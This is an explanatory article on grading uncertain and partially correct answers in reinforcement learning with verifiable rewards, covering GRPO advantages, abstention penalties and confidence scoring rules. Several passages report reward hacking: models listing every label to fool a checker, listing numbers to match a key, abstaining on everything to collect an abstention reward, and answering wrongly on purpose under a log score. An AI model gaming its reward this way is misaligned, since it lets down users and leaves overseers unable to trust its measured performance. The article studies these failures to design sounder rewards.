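# Grading uncertain and partially correct answers when the verifier checks only the final result

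## What a final-answer check rewards and what it misses

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes a response, the program compares the final answer with a key, and the training algorithm makes responses with matching answers more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly published training recipe, named the method. By September 2026, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) described it as the standard recipe for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

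The reward is usually binary, with one for a response that the check accepts and zero otherwise. Many useful responses fit neither number well. A model may admit that it does not know, attach a confidence to its answer, give a range, or make the answer depend on something the question left open. It may also reason soundly but make an arithmetic mistake in the last line. It is easy to give such responses partial credit, meaning a reward between those for a fully correct response and a worthless one, but worse responses may then earn the same credit.

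### One round of training

An outcome verifier is a program that checks only the final result of a response and ignores how the response reached it. It might compare the result with an answer key or run a suite of tests on a computer program. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Here, each action is a whole response.

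*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a typical training loop. At each step, the model randomly samples 16 responses to each of 32 questions. It must put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a rule-based program can find it and set the reward by comparing it with the known answer. DeepSeek added a second reward for placing the reasoning between the right tags. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by this method alone for 10,400 steps, and the model's first-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

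The adjustment relies on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each response with the others to the same question. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage raises the probability of the response, and a negative one lowers it. The algorithm caps the size of each change, and DeepSeek's version also adds a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the model.

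If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation. The population version used here divides by eight, while the sample version divides by seven and gives +1.62 and −0.54.

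The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage. In a wrong response, the algorithm therefore makes the good steps less likely along with the bad one. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that such groups are common even with a faultless verifier. A policy that solves a problem once in twenty tries will fail every attempt in a group of eight about 66% of the time.

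### Six answers to a question about a tank

In one school problem, an empty tank has a capacity of 1,200 litres. A tap fills it at 40 litres a minute, and a drain removes 10 litres a minute when open. How long does the tank take to fill?

The answer key gives 40 minutes, which is 1,200 divided by a net inflow of 30. That is right if the drain is open, but the problem doesn't specify whether it is. If the drain is closed, the answer is 30 minutes.

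The table gives the binary reward for six responses under two methods of finding the final answer. The first method takes the contents of the box. Assume that the fifth response boxes only "40" and that the conditional answer and the range are each boxed in full. The second method takes the last number in the response, as *Tulu 3* did for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems much like this one.

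| Response | Boxed answer | Last number |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (a lucky guess) | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| 45 (sound method, arithmetic slip) | 0 | 0 |
| "40 if the drain is open, 30 if it is shut" | 0 | 0 |
| "40, and I am 70% sure" | 1 | 0 |
| "Between 30 and 50" | 0 | 0 |

The conditional response is arguably the best of the six, but it earns nothing. Under the last-number rule, its reward depends on word order, so "30 if the drain is shut, 40 if it is open" earns a reward of one because its last number is 40. "40, and I am 70% sure" fails that rule because the program extracts 70, while "I am 70% sure it is 40" passes. Under the boxed rule, the model earns the same reward whether it writes 5% or 100%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, object more generally that a binary reward treats a guess like a sure answer and an abstention (declining to answer)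 like an error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, conclude that such grading rewards guessing.

Adding two worthless responses, such as "7" and "the tank never fills", makes a group of eight. Two of the eight match under the boxed rule, so the figures above apply. The lucky guess gets +1.73. The abstention, the slip, the conditional answer, the range and the two worthless responses all get −0.58, so GRPO lowers the probability of the careful conditional answer as strongly as that of "7".

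### Verifier errors and reward hacks

Verifiers commonly produce both false positives, where they accept a wrong response, and false negatives, where they reject a right one. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) reworded correct mathematical answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four widely used verifiers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. For one common configuration, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop after the expression could be enough to get a correct answer rejected. The main cause may be different in real model output. *TinyV* (2025) attributes most of the false negatives it examined to ordinary words in the response or the answer key. In the tank example, a verifier might reject "two thirds of an hour" for this reason.

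Xin also found false positives from a verifier that allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. It rejected answers that were off by one when the reference answer was below 10,000, but accepted them for reference answers of 10,000 or more.

Whether a verdict counts as an error depends on what the designer wanted, so better string matching can't settle the question. Gupta and Joshi note that if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, a correct answer from flawed steps is a false positive. By that standard, the lucky guess of 40 is a false positive. The zero for the conditional answer is a false negative if the designer wants true statements about tanks, but it is correct if the designer wants the number in the key.

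A reward hack is behaviour that raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, and sometimes while making it worse. Suppose someone tries to give credit for ranges and conditional answers by accepting any response that contains the number 40. A response listing every whole number from 1 to 100 then earns full marks on this problem and on many others. Gupta and Joshi report a similar real case. A benchmark asked models to find the general rule behind a set of labelled examples, but its checker tested only the labels that the rule produced. Models trained against it learned to list the labels one by one, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

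### Two purposes of partial credit

People who propose partial credit tend to want one of two things, and they do not always say which.

One purpose of partial credit is to help the model learn to produce fully correct answers. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that when no sampled response to a hard question is correct, an outcome reward gives the model nothing to learn from, and some training methods discard the question. If the correct answer is 40, partial credit for a response that reached 45 by a sound method would set it apart from the other wrong responses and make the policy more likely to use that method. The designer can remove this credit once the policy regularly reaches 40.

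The other purpose of partial credit is to record that a partial or hedged answer is useful to the person who asked. Someone who reads "40 if the drain is open, 30 if it is shut" can look at the drain, and someone who reads "between 30 and 50" knows when to come back and check. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a bluffing model asked for a date answers "September 30", while an honest one might answer "Sometime in autumn". This credit should stay for as long as users ask questions that the model cannot fully answer.

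A scheme that serves one purpose can harm the other. The response of 45 deserves credit as a step in learning, but a user who trusts it leaves the tap running five minutes too long and, with the drain open, spills 150 litres. The GRPO formula causes harm in the opposite direction. If a designer decides that "between 30 and 50" is worth 0.3 to a user, and it is the only response in a group of eight to earn anything, the mean is 0.0375, the standard deviation is 0.099, and the advantage is +2.65. A lone correct answer with a reward of 1 would get the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. Even if 0.3 fairly reflects the range's value to the user, the update on that question favours ranges as strongly as it would have favoured the right answer.

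Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, gives the two different values, 0.26 and 0.88. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes a drawback of this change, which is that questions the model almost always gets wrong carry less weight, even though a rare success on one of them may be just what the model should learn from.

Experimental results differ on how sharp the conflict is in practice. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that include accurate confidence in the training objective. Both made the model's confidence more accurate, but the model solved noticeably fewer AIME problems than it did with plain GRPO. Damani and colleagues, who devised one of the two methods, found almost no loss of accuracy on a question-answering task, where the model answered 62.1% of questions correctly with their method and 63.0% without it.

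### What binary rewards do to abstention and confidence

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that part of the apparent gain from RLVR comes from models giving confident answers instead of abstaining. In their comparison of models on factual questions, DeepSeek-V3, a general chat model, left 480 unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, its counterpart with reinforcement learning, left 81. Accuracy on the newly attempted questions was modest.

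In the other comparisons, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters left 1,136 questions unanswered. A version trained to imitate worked reasoning, with no reinforcement learning, left 102, and a version with reinforcement learning left 103. At 32 billion parameters, the counts were 2,492, 76 and 63. Nearly all of the drop at both sizes appeared with imitation alone, so the table is weak evidence against the binary reward in particular.

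*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) provides better evidence by comparing the same models before and after reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. Correct answers earned a reward of one, while errors and refusals earned zero. On one set of word problems with no determinate answer, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%, and the rates of the other three models also fell. In one example, which resembles the tank with its unmentioned drain, someone writes consecutive integers on a blackboard and erases one, but the problem doesn't say that the integers start at 1. The model assumed without justification that there were eighteen integers and answered 37.

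Training with a binary reward for the final answer can improve calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct, on the training dataset while worsening it on others. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. Zero is perfect. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a binary reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other datasets.

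Calibration improved on HotpotQA because the model answered more questions correctly (accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%). It did not get better at telling which of its answers were right. After training, it got 37% of HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37. On the other datasets, it got 46% wrong and had a calibration error of 0.46. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A model that gave full confidence to every answer would produce the same numbers.

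Ma and colleagues saw the same shift towards certainty when they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. Average confidence on AIME problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of calibration error that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. But for the DeepSeek pair that Tu and colleagues studied, calibration error on questions both models attempted fell from 0.496 to 0.317. DeepSeek-R1's training also included imitation and rewards based on human preferences, so its better calibration is weak evidence about the effect of a binary reward alone. The evidence for a loss of abstention is firmer than the evidence for a change in calibration.

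### Why the binary reward persists

The most obvious reason to use a final-answer check is cost. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, notes that checkable rewards remove both the expense of collecting human preferences and their subjectivity. With an answer key, a program can grade millions of responses without further human labour.

The binary reward is also comparatively hard to game. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models, which are neural networks that score responses, for its reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. In *Tulu 3*, adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward gave worse results than using the verifiable reward alone. Rule-based checkers make many mistakes, but in mathematics most are false negatives, which waste good responses but don't reinforce bad behavior as false positives can. In the studies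 that Gupta and Joshi collected, at least 99% of the answers that checkers accepted were truly correct, and checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers.

Finally, a reward of one or zero is easy to justify. An answer of 40 either matches the key or doesn't, but anyone who gives "between 30 and 50" a reward of 0.3 has to explain why it isn't 0.2 and decide what "between 1 and 1,000" should get. The training loop itself allows partial rewards, since the survey's definition of a verifiable reward permits any whole number from zero up to a maximum, and GRPO accepts any numerical reward.

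## Setting the reward for "I don't know"

A binary reward encourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two models that know the same facts. Model A admits when it is unsure, while Model B guesses. They score equally on the questions they know, but Model B scores higher overall whenever any of its guesses are right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that under a binary reward some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes about the possible answers.

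They also give a real example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and left the rest unanswered. o4-mini had the higher accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%), so its lower accuracy had come from leaving questions unanswered rather than from being less able to answer them.

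### From a penalty to a threshold

The usual remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$. If the model's answer has probability $q$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is

$$q - L(1-q)$$

This is greater than zero, the reward for abstaining, when

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The table shows how the rule applies to two models answering the tank question, one with 70% confidence that 40 matches the answer key and the other with 95%.

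| Penalty $L$ | Answer if more than | Expected reward at 70% | Expected reward at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% sure | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| 3 | 75% sure | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| 9 | 90% sure | −2.0 | +0.5 |

A designer can get the same thresholds by paying for abstention instead. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, a model should answer when it is more than 75% sure. For any three rewards, the threshold is

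$$\frac{r_{\text{abstain}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{correct}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Adding a constant to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the threshold where it was.

No single threshold suits every question. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. They therefore propose writing the scoring rule into the prompt, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and say "I don't know" when the penalty is high.

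In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested on SimpleQA with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Stating the scoring rule changed which methods looked worth adopting. In one simple safeguard, a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered all four models' scores, including Gemini 3 Pro's, which fell from 0.71 to 0.61. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised all four scores, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

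### Training with a fixed penalty

These models had no special training on the scoring rule. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) put the penalty into the training reward, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so $L = 1$ and the threshold is 50%. They trained two models with GRPO and tested them on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. A comparison run gave abstentions the same −1 as wrong answers. The table shows averages over the four sets.

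| Model | Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | −1 | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 0 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Llama's share of correct answers fell by about 8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers fell by 29, which is a net improvement if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one.

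GRPO can teach this because each group of responses shows whether the model is accurate enough on that question to answer it. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive exactly when the group's mean reward is negative. With $c$ correct and $w$ wrong responses, the mean is negative when $c < Lw$, or equivalently when the share of attempts that are correct is below $L/(1+L)$. For example, at $L = 1$, a group with one correct response, six wrong ones and one abstention has a mean of −0.625, so training makes abstention more likely. If the group instead has four correct responses, three wrong ones and one abstention, the mean is +0.125 and abstention becomes less likely.

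The trained models still missed the threshold on hard questions. In MuSiQue, each question requires several linked facts. Without documents, Qwen answered only 8.9% of the questions, and about 40% of those answers were correct. A policy that followed the rule would have been right on at least half of the questions it answered. Both models scored below zero on MuSiQue, with and without documents.

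A fixed penalty also ties each trained model to one threshold. Reinforced Hesitation, a method from Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), deals with this by training a separate model for each penalty, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026). Mohamadi and colleagues argued that one model lacks the capacity to serve every penalty at once. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that their single model responded only weakly when told the penalty, while the specialised models did well at high penalties.

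### Varying the reward for abstention

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and varied the reward for "I don't know". By the formula above, an abstention reward of $r$ sets the threshold at $(1 + r)/2$. They trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions with four options, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The cells below give the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

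| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

When the reward for "I don't know" is −0.5, the confidence threshold for answering is 25%, which is also the chance that a blind guess among four options is right. Abstaining therefore never has a higher expected reward than guessing, and both models stopped abstaining.

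The figures from Jha and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that rewards of about −0.25 to 0.3 for abstaining consistently reduce wrong answers on multiple-choice questions without a severe loss of accuracy. Compared with untrained Qwen, which already had the option to abstain, Qwen trained with a reward of −0.25 gave more wrong answers, and with a reward of 0 it gave about the same number. Only a reward of 0.3 clearly reduced wrong answers, but Granite trained with that reward answered no questions. The test set had only about 100 questions, so a difference of five points could easily be chance.

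Open-ended questions raised a different problem, because the model almost never abstained to begin with. On MATH, a set of competition problems without answer options, Granite said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before reinforcement learning. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight responses contains an abstention, and GRPO can't reinforce a response that the model never samples. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25, Granite solved 66% of the problems, got 34% wrong and never abstained.

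Jha and colleagues first trained Granite to imitate example answers, 30% of which they had randomly replaced with "I don't know", so that its samples would include abstentions. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, the model gave correct answers 35% of the time, gave wrong answers 26% of the time and abstained 39% of the time. Its error rate was half that of the untrained model. Compared with the run that never abstained, wrong answers fell by 8 percentage points and correct answers fell by 31.

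Jha and colleagues expected better results from replacing only the answers to questions Granite had got wrong, but this version did worse, with 21% correct and 34% wrong. About 60% of its responses were already abstentions after the imitation stage, and the researchers think reinforcement learning could not undo the damage.

### How the size of the penalty cancels out

Kalai and colleagues propose training one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states. According to He and colleagues, Wu and colleagues tried this with Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT). For each prompt, they drew a random target $p$, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty to $p/(1-p)$, which makes $p$ the threshold. The model's rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the target. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on many targets at once.

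He and colleagues reproduced the failure and traced it largely to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the same step that gave a lone range as large an advantage as a lone correct answer. Suppose a group contains only two reward values, and a share $\rho$ of the responses receives the higher one, $r_H$, while the rest receive $r_L$. The mean and standard deviation are

$$\mu = \rho\, r_H + (1-\rho)\, r_L, \qquad \sigma = (r_H - r_L)\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$$

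The higher reward lies $(1-\rho)(r_H - r_L)$ above the mean, and the lower one lies $\rho(r_H - r_L)$ below it. Dividing by $\sigma$ removes the gap $r_H - r_L$ from both:

$$A_H = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad A_L = -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

With six correct answers and two wrong ones, $\rho$ is 0.75 and the advantages are 0.58 and −1.73, whatever an error costs.

| Penalty | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages (correct, wrong) | Without the division |
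|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.87 | +0.58, −1.73 | +0.5, −1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.73 | +0.58, −1.73 | +1.0, −3.0 |
| 9 | −1.5 | 4.33 | +0.58, −1.73 | +2.5, −7.5 |

Groups that mix abstentions with only wrong answers, or with only correct ones, have the same defect. The size of the penalty matters only when a group contains all three outcomes. With five correct responses, two wrong ones and one abstention, the mean reward is +0.375 at a penalty of 1, so the abstention becomes less likely. At a penalty of 3, the mean is −0.125 and the abstention becomes more likely.

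He and colleagues found that groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer during training, while groups with a single outcome, which provide no learning signal, came to dominate. The abstention reward did matter in Jha and colleagues' multiple-choice runs, which also used GRPO. Both models initially abstained on about 7% of questions, so groups with all three outcomes may have been more common there.

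### Restoring the penalty

He and colleagues call their repair RLEC. Like Dr. GRPO, it omits the division, which gives the advantages in the last column of the table. But without the division, prompts with high targets can dominate the updates and make training unstable, because the penalty is 9 at a target of 90% and 99 at a target of 99%.

RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards for a given target by $(1-p)^b$. This leaves the threshold at $p$, and $b$ controls how far the rewards shrink at high targets:

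$$r_{\text{correct}} = (1-p)^b, \qquad r_{\text{wrong}} = -p(1-p)^{b-1}, \qquad r_{\text{abstain}} = 0$$

At a target of 90%, setting $b = 0$ gives the original rewards of 1 and −9, and setting $b = 1$ gives 0.1 and −0.9.

Neither setting worked well throughout training. With $b = 0$, the model soon learned to tell targets apart, but its abstention rate swung sharply. With $b = 1$, it barely distinguished them. One possible reason is that when $b = 1$, the rewards for correct and wrong answers differ by 1 at every target, so the target again cancels out of the advantages in groups without abstentions. For example, in a group of six correct and two wrong answers, the advantages are always +0.25 for correct answers and −0.75 for wrong ones.

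RLEC raises $b$ steadily from 0 to 1 during training. Different choices of $b$ gave broadly similar scores on the test sets, so the case for this schedule is weaker than the case for dropping the division. When He and colleagues put the division back, the abstention curves for different targets nearly overlapped again.

They trained two Qwen3 models on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions, with targets from 0 to 90%, and tested them on eight benchmarks. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with a binary reward, with ERT or with TruthRL's fixed penalty hardly changed their behaviour as the target rose. The model lost little knowledge in learning to follow the target. With a target of zero, it got 57.4% of all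 questions right, against 58.2% after training with a binary reward.

An accuracy of 81% is still below the 90% requested, and much of the shortfall comes from obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the same model could correctly answer fewer than 5% of the questions. Its accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the target in the prompt, hardly better than the 39-point shortfall after binary training. On AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge, the shortfall was 26 points, compared with 29 after binary training. The larger 30-billion-parameter model fell 37 points short on SimpleQA Verified.

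He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions come from missing facts, so the model has little basis for telling which questions it can answer. The model abstained more than the one trained with a binary reward and so lost fewer points, but it would have lost none by abstaining every time.

### Blanket abstention

A policy can exploit any reward for abstaining by declining questions it could have answered. When Jha and colleagues set the abstention reward to 0.3, Granite abstained on everything and earned 0.3 per question. Answering everything, as it did when the reward was −0.5, would have earned about −0.02. The selective policy it learned at a reward of 0 would have earned 0.15 − 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.78, or about 0.32. That is only about 0.02 more than abstaining on everything, so the training signal favoring selective answering was weak.

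Blanket abstention is also hard to leave. Once all the responses in a group abstain, nothing pushes the policy back towards answering.

The rate of wrong answers does not show whether a model abstains too often, because it falls both when the model learns more and when it declines to answer. For comparison with TruthRL, Wei and colleagues trained the same Qwen model to imitate "I don't know" on every question it had never answered correctly in 256 attempts. Without documents, the resulting model answered 11.3% of the test questions wrongly, slightly fewer than the 12.9% under TruthRL. But it answered only 9.8% correctly, about half of TruthRL's 18.6%. It is a warning sign if correct answers fall along with wrong ones, or if the model abstains more and more on questions it used to get right.

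*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model abstains on the right questions by asking for its best guess after each abstention. The guesses are used to measure the share of would-be errors that the model avoided by abstaining and the share of correct answers that it still gave. Adding the two shares and subtracting 1 gives a score of 1 for a model that abstains on exactly the questions it would get wrong, and 0 for a model that abstains on everything or at random.

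When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions in PopQA, a set weighted towards little-known facts, and got 22% of those answers wrong. It withheld 88% of its wrong answers but also more than half of its correct ones, for a score of 0.35. Given the same instruction, Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions.

I-CALM, a prompting method that requires no training, tells the model it will receive 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for abstaining. It also asks the model to state its confidence and lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and kept 81% of its correct answers. Its score rose to 0.44, even though a larger share of its answers were wrong (36%) than with the cruder prompt.

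### Abstaining more without following the threshold

The rewards announced in I-CALM imply a threshold of 70%, but only about 64% of GPT-5 mini's answers were correct. Moon directly tested whether models follow a threshold stated in the prompt, using 12 checkpoints (saved versions) of openly published models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

At a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of 500 short factual questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. Making the threshold stricter, from 50% to 90%, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. Most of the extra abstention was a response to the wording, but a designer who looked only at the abstention rate could have thought the models were following the threshold.

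Individual questions provide a stricter check. If a model's confidence in an answer stays fixed, it shouldn't decline at a threshold of 50% and then answer at 75%. One checkpoint made this kind of reversal on 40% of the questions, and the average was 13.5%. The threshold still had little effect on the models' choices when the prompt stated how likely their answer was to be correct, so poor estimates of their own accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

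Moon then trained OLMo 3 7B, one of these models, to imitate the right decision at thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a threshold it hadn't been trained on, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. At 75%, however, it still scored no better than a model that always abstains. Its learned caution was also fragile, since adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt led it to answer 93% of questions at the 75% threshold.

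This training used imitation, so it doesn't contradict the RLEC results, and a Qwen model trained the same way beat constant abstention at 75%. But the tests apply to any trained policy. A designer can vary the threshold and the wording one at a time and look for reversals on individual questions.

The verifier also has to recognise abstentions. Under the plain scoring rule, the language model that graded Moon's replies counted 20.4% of them as abstentions, but only 12.7% stated the abstention in the first sentence. A rule that searched that sentence for a phrase such as "I don't know" would have counted the other abstentions as attempts. Jha and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring "I don't know" to go in the same box as any other answer.

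Moon also tried having a program, rather than the model, decide whether to answer. The program asked the model how likely its answer was to be right, corrected that figure using questions with known answers, and compared it with the threshold. Coverage, the share of questions answered, then fell as the threshold rose, as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The correction did not always work on new material. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, the program answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than always abstaining.

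## Scoring a stated confidence

Moon's program needed the model's estimate of how likely it was to be right to decide when to answer. If the model includes this estimate in its response, the user can decide whether to rely on the answer. A user might accept an answer about a water tank at 70% confidence but look up a drug dose given with the same confidence. An outcome verifier is enough to train a model to state its confidence, because the reward formula can compare that confidence with whether the verifier marked the answer correct.

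### Why an honest probability scores best

Under a proper scoring rule, the honest probability has the best expected score. The two best-known rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Let $q$ be the stated confidence, and let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Written as penalties, the two scores are

$$\text{Brier} = (q-c)^2, \qquad \text{log} = -c\ln q-(1-c)\ln(1-q)$$

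The table gives the average penalty for a model whose answer has a 70% chance of being right. The last column uses the plain distance between $q$ and $c$, which is not a proper scoring rule.

| Stated confidence | Brier | Log | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The Brier and log penalties are lowest at 70%, while the distance keeps falling as the model overstates its confidence. If the true probability is $p$ and the model states $q$, the expected Brier penalty is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$. The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the second is zero only when $q = p$.

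### Adding confidence to correctness

If a reward scores only the stated confidence, a model can easily exploit it by giving a worthless answer and stating zero confidence in it. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the Brier score as its reward, it ended up writing empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the Brier penalty from the usual binary reward:

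$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

The response "40, and I am 70% sure" scores 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 if 40 matches the answer key, and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 if it doesn't. The model writes the answer and the confidence in separate tagged fields, so the verifier can't read the 70 as the answer.

The expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Under RLCR, the model maximizes its expected reward for any answer by stating a confidence $q$ equal to $p$, the probability that the answer matches the key. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. If 40 has a 70% chance of matching the key and 30 has a 25% chance, stating those probabilities earns 0.49 and 0.06 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, as does an abstention with zero confidence that the verifier marks wrong. RLCR therefore still encourages guessing,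 but it also rewards the model for stating accurately how likely each guess is to be right.

The incentive to be right is weaker on hard questions, where stated confidence tends to be low. At a stated confidence of $q$, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one, so the difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%. Under a binary reward, the difference is always 1.

### Why the log score can fail

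With the log score in place of the Brier score, an honest model's expected reward is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, scores 0. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose. The same is true for any question the model has less than about a 65% chance of answering correctly.

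The trouble arises because the log penalty has no upper limit. A right answer stated with 1% confidence incurs a penalty of 4.6, far more than the reward of 1 for correctness. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so it is never larger than the reward. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule will work if the reward for correctness is large enough.

A small experiment also produced the failure. A model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, then could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the log score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time. With the Brier score, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02. Training with the log score did not cause this failure on HotpotQA, where the model answered 59.5% of questions correctly, slightly fewer than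 with the Brier score.

### What RLCR achieved

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Before stating its confidence, the model wrote a short analysis of what might be wrong with its answer.

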